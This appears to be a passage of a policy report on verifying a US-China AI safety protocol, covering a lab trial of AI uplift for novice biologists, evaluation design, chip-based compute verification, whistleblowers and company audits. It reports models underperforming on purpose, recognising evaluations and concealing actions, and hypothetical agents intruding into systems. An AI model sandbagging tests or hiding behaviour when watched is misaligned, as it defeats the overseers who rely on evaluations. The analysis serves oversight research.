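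Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI. It distinguishes two meanings, one in which a system stops following rules or human wishes and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. These roughly match the two halves of the definition of an uncontrolled agent.

Other parts of the framework would be hard for Washington to accept. It lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, on the grounds that some countries use them to cut off the supply of chips and software. According to the South Korean news site OhmyNews, the framework covers both the catastrophic dangers American lawmakers discuss and content that threatens China's ideological security. A joint list could include only the dangers both governments recognize.

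The framework also doesn't show that China already tests its models thoroughly. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system of company self-assessments, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a center under the internet regulator, listed regular professional testing of safety guardrails among the gaps China urgently needed to fill (央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) quotes both).

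### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

To turn "meaningfully assist" into a threshold, governments need to know how much AI models help people in a real laboratory. The best public evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025.

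The study randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The companies' filters against dangerous biological requests were switched off. The other 76 participants had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

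| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2 percent) | 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

The main result, in the first row, shows no benefit from AI. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but met it when the researchers counted only people who had attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

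The participants' experience may explain why the effect was small. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not tell they were wrong. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The researchers acknowledge that the trial was too small to settle the question. They had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but only 6.6 percent did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that 6.6 percent success rate. The study also left out setting up a laboratory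 and obtaining materials, and it did not ask anyone to carry out the whole procedure.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. This is unlikely to have affected the main result, because the study used randomization, blind judging and a publicly registered plan.

### How tests can disagree without being wrong

Other evidence looks much more alarming. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic training make biological weapons. In one of the company's small trials, plans for obtaining such weapons scored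 about two and a half times as high when participants had Opus 4 as when they had only the internet.

Participants in the Boston trial had access to both of these models, so better models cannot explain the difference. The tests differed in their tasks and participants.

| Evidence | Who used the model | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Virology Capabilities Test* | Nobody; testers put expert questions to it | Knowledge of laboratory problems |
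| Anthropic's planning trial | Participants writing a plan | Quality of a document |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices in a laboratory | Completed physical work |
| Evaluation of Kimi K2.5 | Testers making forbidden requests | Willingness to help |

A model can give better answers than a virologist and still be of limited use to a beginner, who doesn't know what to ask and may ruin the cells anyway. It can also improve a written plan without improving the planner's laboratory skills. Anthropic's precaution and the trial's main result also conflict less than they seem to. The trial did not detect a benefit, but its range of plausible effects included a considerable one, and a company that waits for proof before adding safeguards could act too late.

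The Kimi K2.5 evaluation that MacCarthy and Schonander cite concerns the model's refusals, not its ability. A very capable model may be fairly safe if it reliably refuses dangerous requests, and one that refuses few of them is harmless if its answers are useless. The Boston trial removed the filters to measure ability without them. To judge how dangerous a released model is, a government needs both measurements, and it should expect the refusals to disappear if the model is open-weight.

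The trial also provides little evidence about people with training. The technician in the earlier example already knows how to handle a virus and could recognize a bad suggestion, so a chatbot that fixed one mistake might help him more than eight weeks of advice would help a student. Misuse reports also involve trained people. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that researchers had used Claude in attempts to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and to adapt bird flu to mammals. Some of them tried to hide the purpose of their work. Such reports don't show whether the model made a difference, and some of the research may have had a legitimate aim.

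### Where a biological threshold could go

Negotiators who wanted to quantify "meaningful" help would first have to decide which kind of user to measure it for. If they called a model dangerous when it doubled a novice's chance of success, they might miss one that doesn't help novices but saves a trained biologist a year.

Joint tests would also need a baseline for measuring uplift, because the tools already available keep improving. If a Chinese open-weight model already explains how to grow a pathogen, an American model with the same knowledge provides no uplift, even though either would have crossed the threshold a year earlier. Each company could then release a model slightly more capable than the last and truthfully report that it adds almost no uplift. A fixed baseline, such as an internet search without AI, would avoid this problem, but it would become less and less like the tools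 a criminal can really use.

If one attempt in a thousand would succeed without AI, multiplying the success rate by 1.4 adds less than one success per thousand attempts. But if AI also led ten times as many people to try, which no laboratory trial measures, the number of successes would rise fourteenfold.

Trials like the one in Boston are the obvious way to measure the effect, but they are slow. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the Boston trial was under way, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case for newer models. A threshold that depended on such trials would always be based on models that companies had already replaced.

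A workable agreement might instead use a quick written test to flag models that may be dangerous, and reserve the expensive trials for checking whether the test's threshold is set at the right level. If a model outscored specialists on an agreed set of questions, its developer would have to apply certain safeguards or show by further testing that they were unnecessary. The test would also flag some harmless models. Governments that accept false alarms in disease reporting might accept them here too, but companies would bear most of the expense.

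### Test questions that nobody should publish

The Seoul ministers planned to share "evaluation datasets, as appropriate". Sharing is fine for tests of fraud or for the basic hacking exercises that students use. But a good test of biological weapons skills has to include questions about the steps where real attempts fail, and its answer key contains ways to get past them. Even without the answers, a reader can learn which steps matter from a list of 300 well-chosen questions.

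Sharing questions can also spoil the test. If they leak onto the internet, developers may include them in training data without noticing, and later models will score well from memory. A developer who wanted its model to look safe could train it to fail or refuse to answer those specific questions.

The United States and China therefore can't simply exchange their biological tests. Each would learn which steps the other considers critical, and neither could be sure that the other kept the material away from its own military. They could instead agree on the type of question, the number of attempts and how to mark answers, and practice the procedure together on harmless material, as the Boston trial did with its harmless virus. Each government would then write its own secret questions and report only whether a model had crossed the danger threshold. They would need a separate way to check that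 each had actually run the test.

Two secret tests may not be equally hard. To compare them, each government could run its own test on the same older open-weight model and share the score. If the model got 30 percent on the American test and 60 percent on the Chinese one, officials would know that the Chinese test was easier, without either side revealing its questions.

### Models that notice the test

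All of this depends on models doing their best when tested. In 2024 Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test after they read a document saying that developers would remove some of their abilities if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99 percent right when a high score had no such consequence and 34 percent when it did. The document effectively gave the model a reason to fail, so the result shows that models can underperform strategically, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

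Models can often recognize a test without being told. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model told them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did. The International AI Safety Report says this has become more common. China's framework describes models that lowered their performance or concealed their actions once they detected an evaluation, and warns that this undermines safety testing. This is one of the few technical problems on which official Chinese and Western-led texts say nearly the same thing.

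A model cannot fake correct answers to hard virology questions, so a high score is good evidence that it has crossed a threshold. A low score is weaker evidence that it hasn't. In tests of refusals, a model that helps with a forbidden request has shown a real weakness, but one that refuses might still comply when it doesn't detect monitoring.

Testers can make a low score more convincing by giving the model extra training on the task, which tends to bring out abilities it has been withholding. This requires the model's parameters. American testers can download those of Kimi K2.5 and do the training themselves, but the parameters of closed American models such as Claude and GPT-5 are not available to Chinese testers. Beijing would have to rely on scores obtained by the company or the US government, even when those scores indicate that a model is harmless.

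## Checking compliance between rival states

A rival state might have to take other things on trust besides test scores for closed models. How well it could check the promises in a protocol depends on what evidence a breach leaves and who holds that evidence.

### Five promises

If both governments promised to report serious incidents, the victims would hold much of the evidence of whether they did. When an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers, the port's logs record it. Over a year, Chinese engineers might trace 20 such intrusions to American companies without help from Washington. If Washington had reported 18 of them, it would probably be reporting most of what it should, but if it had reported only five, China would have good reason to complain. Chinese logs cannot show when Washington learned of an intrusion, though, and only the American company's dated records could.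 An incident that harmed nobody abroad might also leave no evidence there.

A promise to test models before release is harder to check, because the developer and its government hold the test records. A state could test a weaker version of the model, or write the report after the release. Hashes would make both riskier. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before release, a developer could send the other government hashes of the model and the test report without revealing their contents. In a later dispute, inspectors could check whether the released model and the report matched the hashes, though they would still have to judge whether the test was any good.

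Outsiders can check safeguards against biological misuse by sending a public chatbot requests it should refuse. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a dishonest developer might recognize the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them safer answers. A rival state also cannot access every model. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. By mid-July it had lifted the controls on one, Fable 5, but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, so Chinese testers could not have tried its safeguards.

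The fourth promise is to keep model weights, a model's trained parameters, from non-state actors. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, so the theft may go unnoticed until a criminal uses the model. The government that had promised to protect the weights could then claim that the criminal had altered an open-weight model, or that the thieves had beaten reasonable security. A government that had deliberately given the weights to a friendly militia could make the same claims.

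The two governments might promise to declare every large training run. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and often several months, so even a secret run needs a building, a power supply and a large staff.

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who holds it | How a state could hide the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Logs of an intrusion that nobody reported; records of when the operator found out | The victim and the operator | Claim that nobody knew, or keep the company quiet |
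| Test models before release | Missing or late test records; a released model that differs from the tested one | The developer and government testers | Test a weaker version, or backdate the report |
| Maintain safeguards against biological misuse | Dangerous answers from a released model | Anyone with access; the developer's logs show real misuse | Give suspected testers safer answers, or deny them access |
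| Keep weights from non-state actors | A copy in criminal hands; unusual file transfers | The developer, police and intelligence agencies | Blame thieves or an open-weight model |
| Declare large training runs | Missing chips, unexplained power use, traces left on chips | Data center operators, chipmakers and power companies | Use a secret site, or describe the work as something else |

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about the last promise, because it is the only one of the five that depends on large physical objects. That promise is also the least relevant to the dangers that led Washington and Beijing to negotiate. The agent in the port could run on a few rented chips, and a gang with an altered model doesn't need a training run of this size.

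### Counting chips and inspecting a sample

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed the scheme from which much of the later work starts. (Chinchilla was a language model built by Google's DeepMind.) Shavit compares the problem to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have to tell civilian uranium enrichment from work on a bomb although both use the same centrifuges. The scheme has five steps:

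1. Governments track every advanced AI chip from the factory onward, so that inspectors know how many each company owns.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory and records its hash. If the moments were predictable, the company could swap in a harmless model just before each one.
3. The company keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
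4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
5. The company and the inspectors together check that the training record would really have produced the model behind each hash. If the record is genuine, it shows whether the run broke the rules.

The first step is possible because few companies can make these chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them, and three firms make the memory. China is trying to build its own chip industry, and the count would miss chips from its factories unless Beijing agreed to let others track them.

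Inspectors can check a small share of a company's chips and still be likely to detect misuse. Suppose the company has misused 1 percent of a very large stock, and that examining a misused chip always reveals the misuse. Each chip picked at random has a 99 percent chance of not having been misused, so the chance that *n* checks find no misuse is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5 percent when *n* reaches 299. About 299 random checks therefore give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one misused chip, whether the company owns 100,000 chips or 10 million.

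The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the company misused only one chip in a thousand, inspectors would need 2,995 checks. If each check detected misuse only half the time, they would need about 598 with the original 1 percent of chips misused. And if the company could keep the misused chips off the list inspectors choose from, no number of checks would find them.

Shavit's formula replaces the 1 percent with the share of a company's chips that a forbidden run would occupy, multiplied by the chance that a chip has saved at least one copy of the model during the inspection period. In one of his examples, a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and trains a model with about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations over a year, which occupies 4,030 chips, or 4 percent. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 percent chance of having saved one in the past 30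 days. The product is about 3.8 percent, and inspecting five chips a month gives a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. Catching a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the same company would require 771 inspections a year, and catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require 24,300. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could detect a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations anywhere in the world, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock of 10 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten put the stock at 20.2 million, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed if his other assumptions held.

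The nuclear comparison has held up well enough that *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the agency's methods one at a time to see which might suit AI. But Shavit acknowledged gaps in his own scheme. Hundreds of thousands of chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Scientists also use these chips for work such as climate modeling, and nobody had a reliable way to tell which jobs were AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and anyone trying to cheat would try to use those.

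### Watching chips from inside and outside

Baker and colleagues turned the problem into a broader system. They want to confirm that a company has described its known computing work honestly, and that it has no further work or chips that it has kept quiet about. They propose six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps, which copy a sample of the data passing between chips
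- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Several layers of verification make cheating harder, because a state that fools the sensors may still be exposed by one of its engineers. But a state will look for the weakest part of the system, so six good methods for monitoring known data centers are of little use if it can build a secret one.

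The first layer relies on chips that will run only approved software and can sign a statement of what they have done. These features would provide the most information about a chip's work, but the company being checked holds the chip and can spend months attacking it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had built to a high standard. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws in chips already in use, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

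Rival states also have to trust whoever designed the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied it had any. China would be unlikely to accept an American chip designed to report to inspectors, and the United States would be equally wary of one from Huawei.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, since engineers from both countries can design them together, take samples apart and fit them to existing chips. Suppose a company declares that 10,000 chips spent March answering questions from chatbot users in one country. If power use stayed at its maximum all night, when most of those users were asleep, inspectors would ask what else the chips were doing. They could also rerun random sections of the declared work on a separate computer and compare the results. But a state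 could hide a small amount of extra work within the measurements' margin of error.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. For example, a meter on the chip that counted its operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari thinks designers should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, since no hardware can withstand every attack by a state.

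In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the most extensive study from Oxford's Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about the medium term. They judge that states could not verify rules on computing in data centers today but could after five years of serious effort. They say states cannot yet verify a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, which is closer to an incident channel, but might be able to in five years. In their view, states can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse.

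They are least hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years. This category includes the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting, that humans should be involved in major military actions. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it will work.

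### Finding data centers that nobody declared

Satellites may be able to reveal a secret data center if it is large enough. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify facilities that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, because their cooling towers are unusual for buildings of that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities, but a data center that a government tries to conceal will also be harder to detect than those in the study.

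A site with ten thousand chips, just small enough to avoid detection by satellite, could train a model that both European Union and California rules treat as potentially dangerous. At Shavit's figure of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each H100, the chips could pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 12 days at full speed. Even at half speed, they would reach California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in less than eight months.

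It is also hard to identify a large data center from electricity records, because smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines use power steadily day and night too. Ansari reports that software could recognize AI training with 95 percent accuracy when data center operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, or published how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. A foreign government would also need the power company's records, which the state being monitored can withhold or falsify.

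Sales records narrow the search. Of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the others probably belong to known firms too, but perhaps a million have no known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* does not address how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was honestly policing its own companies, the question that matters most for a bilateral protocol.

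Inspectors can visit declared sites in person or by video. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), remote video inspections are relatively established, as are live tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. The paper also describes a newer method that checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted server. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, it must be within 750 kilometers, since no signal travels faster than light. The United States could try these methods on the chips it exports, and governments could later adapt the successful ones for an agreement on AI.

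All of these checks can still miss hidden research. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), even a full review of the code on monitored chips cannot rule out progress in secret data centers.

### Asking the people who work there

People can reveal a violation that leaves no physical trace. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs in which employees could see some of what their employer had told inspectors and would regularly meet the inspectors in person, which would make the employees harder to silence. A reward or a promise of anonymity might encourage them to speak. In interviews, inspectors would question staff separately and compare their answers. The trilateral visits to biological sites in the 1990s produced some of their best evidence this way.

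Insiders are more likely to expose a violation when a project involves many people. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one would do so. For a hand-picked team of 20, the chance drops to 18 percent. It could be much lower in practice, because a government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. AI systems that write most of a company's code may also soon let small teams carry out large projects.

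The table compares how ready the main methods are, based on assessments from Baker and colleagues, Ansari, Harack and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Satellite images | In use | Data centers below 10 megawatts look ordinary |
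| Energy monitoring | Can find large users now; recognizing AI work reliably needs more engineering | Other industries use power in similar ways |
| Video inspections | Relatively established | They cover only sites that inspectors know about |
| Location checks by response time | New | They depend on the security of the chip |
| Records of training runs | Unsolved research problems | A company might forge a convincing record |
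| Network taps and sensors | Need development and testing | Small amounts of undeclared work may go unnoticed |
| Meters inside chips | Up to four years to develop, then about four to spread | The owner can attack the chip |
| Data center that both sides have verified | Perhaps a few years, with serious effort | Both sides have to trust the equipment |

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose inspectors monitor 1,000 sites, ten of which are breaking the rules. Their test detects 95 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant sites. On average, it will flag 9.5 sites that are breaking the rules and 49.5 that are not, so only about 16 percent of the 59 alarms will be real.

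The test is fairly accurate, but most of its alarms are false because honest sites far outnumber cheating ones. If half the sites were cheating, 95 percent of the alarms would be real. A government that thinks its rival cheats often will therefore be more likely to believe an alarm than one that thinks cheating is rare.

A second test of the flagged sites would help a lot. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would leave between 11 and 12 alarms, about 78 percent of them real. But two tests of electricity use would tend to make the same mistakes, because a paper mill that looks like a data center on one power meter will look like one on another. Inspectors would do better to check a suspicious power bill against satellite images or an interview.

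Rivals also need an agreed way to respond to an alarm that is probably false. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting clarification, then carrying out a focused investigation. If doubts remained, the verifying side could demand closer checks, a temporary shutdown of the suspicious computers or, eventually, partial penalties. Without such steps, Washington might have to choose between ignoring an alarm and publicly accusing China of cheating.

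### Secrets, software and small laboratories

States resist inspection mainly because it exposes secrets. An inspector who can tell what a chip has been doing may also learn how to build the AI model that ran on it. The most promising remedy is to have a computer do the inspection. Harack and colleagues propose a data center whose equipment both sides have checked. The United States could supply an encrypted model and China a secret set of test questions. Only the result, pass or fail, would leave the building.

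Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. The pilot is encouraging, but the British government and an American company had little reason to attack each other's equipment. Shavit suggests that companies could remove a server's storage drives and send the server to a neutral site for physical inspection, which would keep foreign inspectors out of their data centers.

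A government could run a hacking agent from an ordinary office because software leaves so little physical trace. Chip inspections cannot solve this problem, and Baker and colleagues limit most of their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months. The victim's and operator's logs provide better evidence about agents, so a protocol could require both governments to preserve logs after an intrusion and exchange the relevant parts.

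Small biological laboratories, which were part of the problem VEREX studied, are harder still to check. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon suggests "societal verification" of the activities of top scientists. Colleagues, students, suppliers and journal editors would notice if a leading virologist abruptly stopped publishing or took a job she would not discuss. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

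Such clues are cheap to collect, and they can point inspectors to a laboratory that satellites would not identify. They work less well in a closed society. The Soviet biological program had been expanding for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. American scientists can talk to reporters with much less risk than Chinese scientists can, so the method would probably reveal more about the United States than about China. It would also miss a technician with a grudge, who is not a top scientist and has no research program for colleagues to follow.

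A government that doesn't report an incident may simply not have known about it, as in the weeks after the Medicare breach. An inquiry from the victim's side, like those under the 1989 US-Soviet agreement, can remove much of this doubt, because the government that receives it can no longer say it had no reason to look. Its reply becomes evidence, and it will lose credibility if it repeatedly finds nothing while independent researchers find many incidents. The two sides could also promise that their companies will review agents' logs within a fixed time, so that failing to look would itself be a violation.

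Private companies hold most of the information needed to check compliance. The reporting duties that Triolo recommends would give governments some of it, and states could also open companies to international inspectors, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Baker and colleagues add that reporting duties help to assign blame. A cloud company that promptly reports a customer's violation was probably not involved, whereas silence about a violation it must have seen suggests that it was.

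MacCarthy and Schonander favor an exchange of best practices, which would avoid most of these problems because neither side would make promises that need checking. That seems like the right approach for the first meetings. But an incident channel makes sense only if each side expects the other to use it, and each will want some way to find out whether the other does.

### Could company audits convince a rival?

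The United States has begun to arrange outside checks on its own AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord, as NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, and set the first milestone dates, which CNA (2026) reports.

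| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor model safety. |
| 31 December 2026 | The companies announce a process for internal controls that should keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". |
| 31 January 2027 | The companies have minimum standards for internal controls in place. |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review its compliance. |

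The controls on unexpected access are relevant to uncontrolled agents. An auditor who could read OpenAI's logs might have found the Medicare breach before OpenAI's own review did, and could later confirm when the company learned of it. An auditor of model safety might check whether a company had tested its models before release. The milestones do not mention biological safeguards, stolen weights or undeclared training runs, so the audits may produce no evidence about promises in those areas.

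Beijing would have several reasons to doubt a favorable report. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and can presumably replace one that causes trouble. The milestones do not specify what the auditor may see, whether it must publish its findings, or whether it may speak to a foreign government. Nobody has promised penalties for a company that fails. The accord also covers no Chinese companies, and Washington would have similar doubts about an auditor hired by Alibaba.

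An unfavorable report would be much more believable than a favorable one. If an auditor reported that a company had lost track of its agents for a month, neither the company nor the White House would gain by inventing the story. Chinese officials could also compare the auditor's dates with the notices they had received from Washington. The audits could therefore help expose a breach, but they are unlikely to convince a suspicious rival that there was none.

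Governments could make their audits more persuasive to a rival by letting it check the auditors. The United States and China have done this for financial accounts. For more than a decade, China refused to let American regulators inspect the accounting firms that audit Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from the exchanges, and in 2022 China allowed the inspections to go ahead in Hong Kong. The American inspectors examined the firms' working papers to see whether the firms had done their job properly, and did not have to audit the companies themselves.

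An AI protocol could copy this arrangement. Chinese officials might visit a neutral city to examine how an American auditor had searched a company's logs and followed up on anything suspicious, but they would not see the model. American officials would do the same with Chinese auditors. In 2022, however, Beijing gave way because its companies wanted to keep their access to American investors. Washington's most obvious offer now is advanced chips, and MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the United States should not even consider trading them for Chinese restraint on AI.
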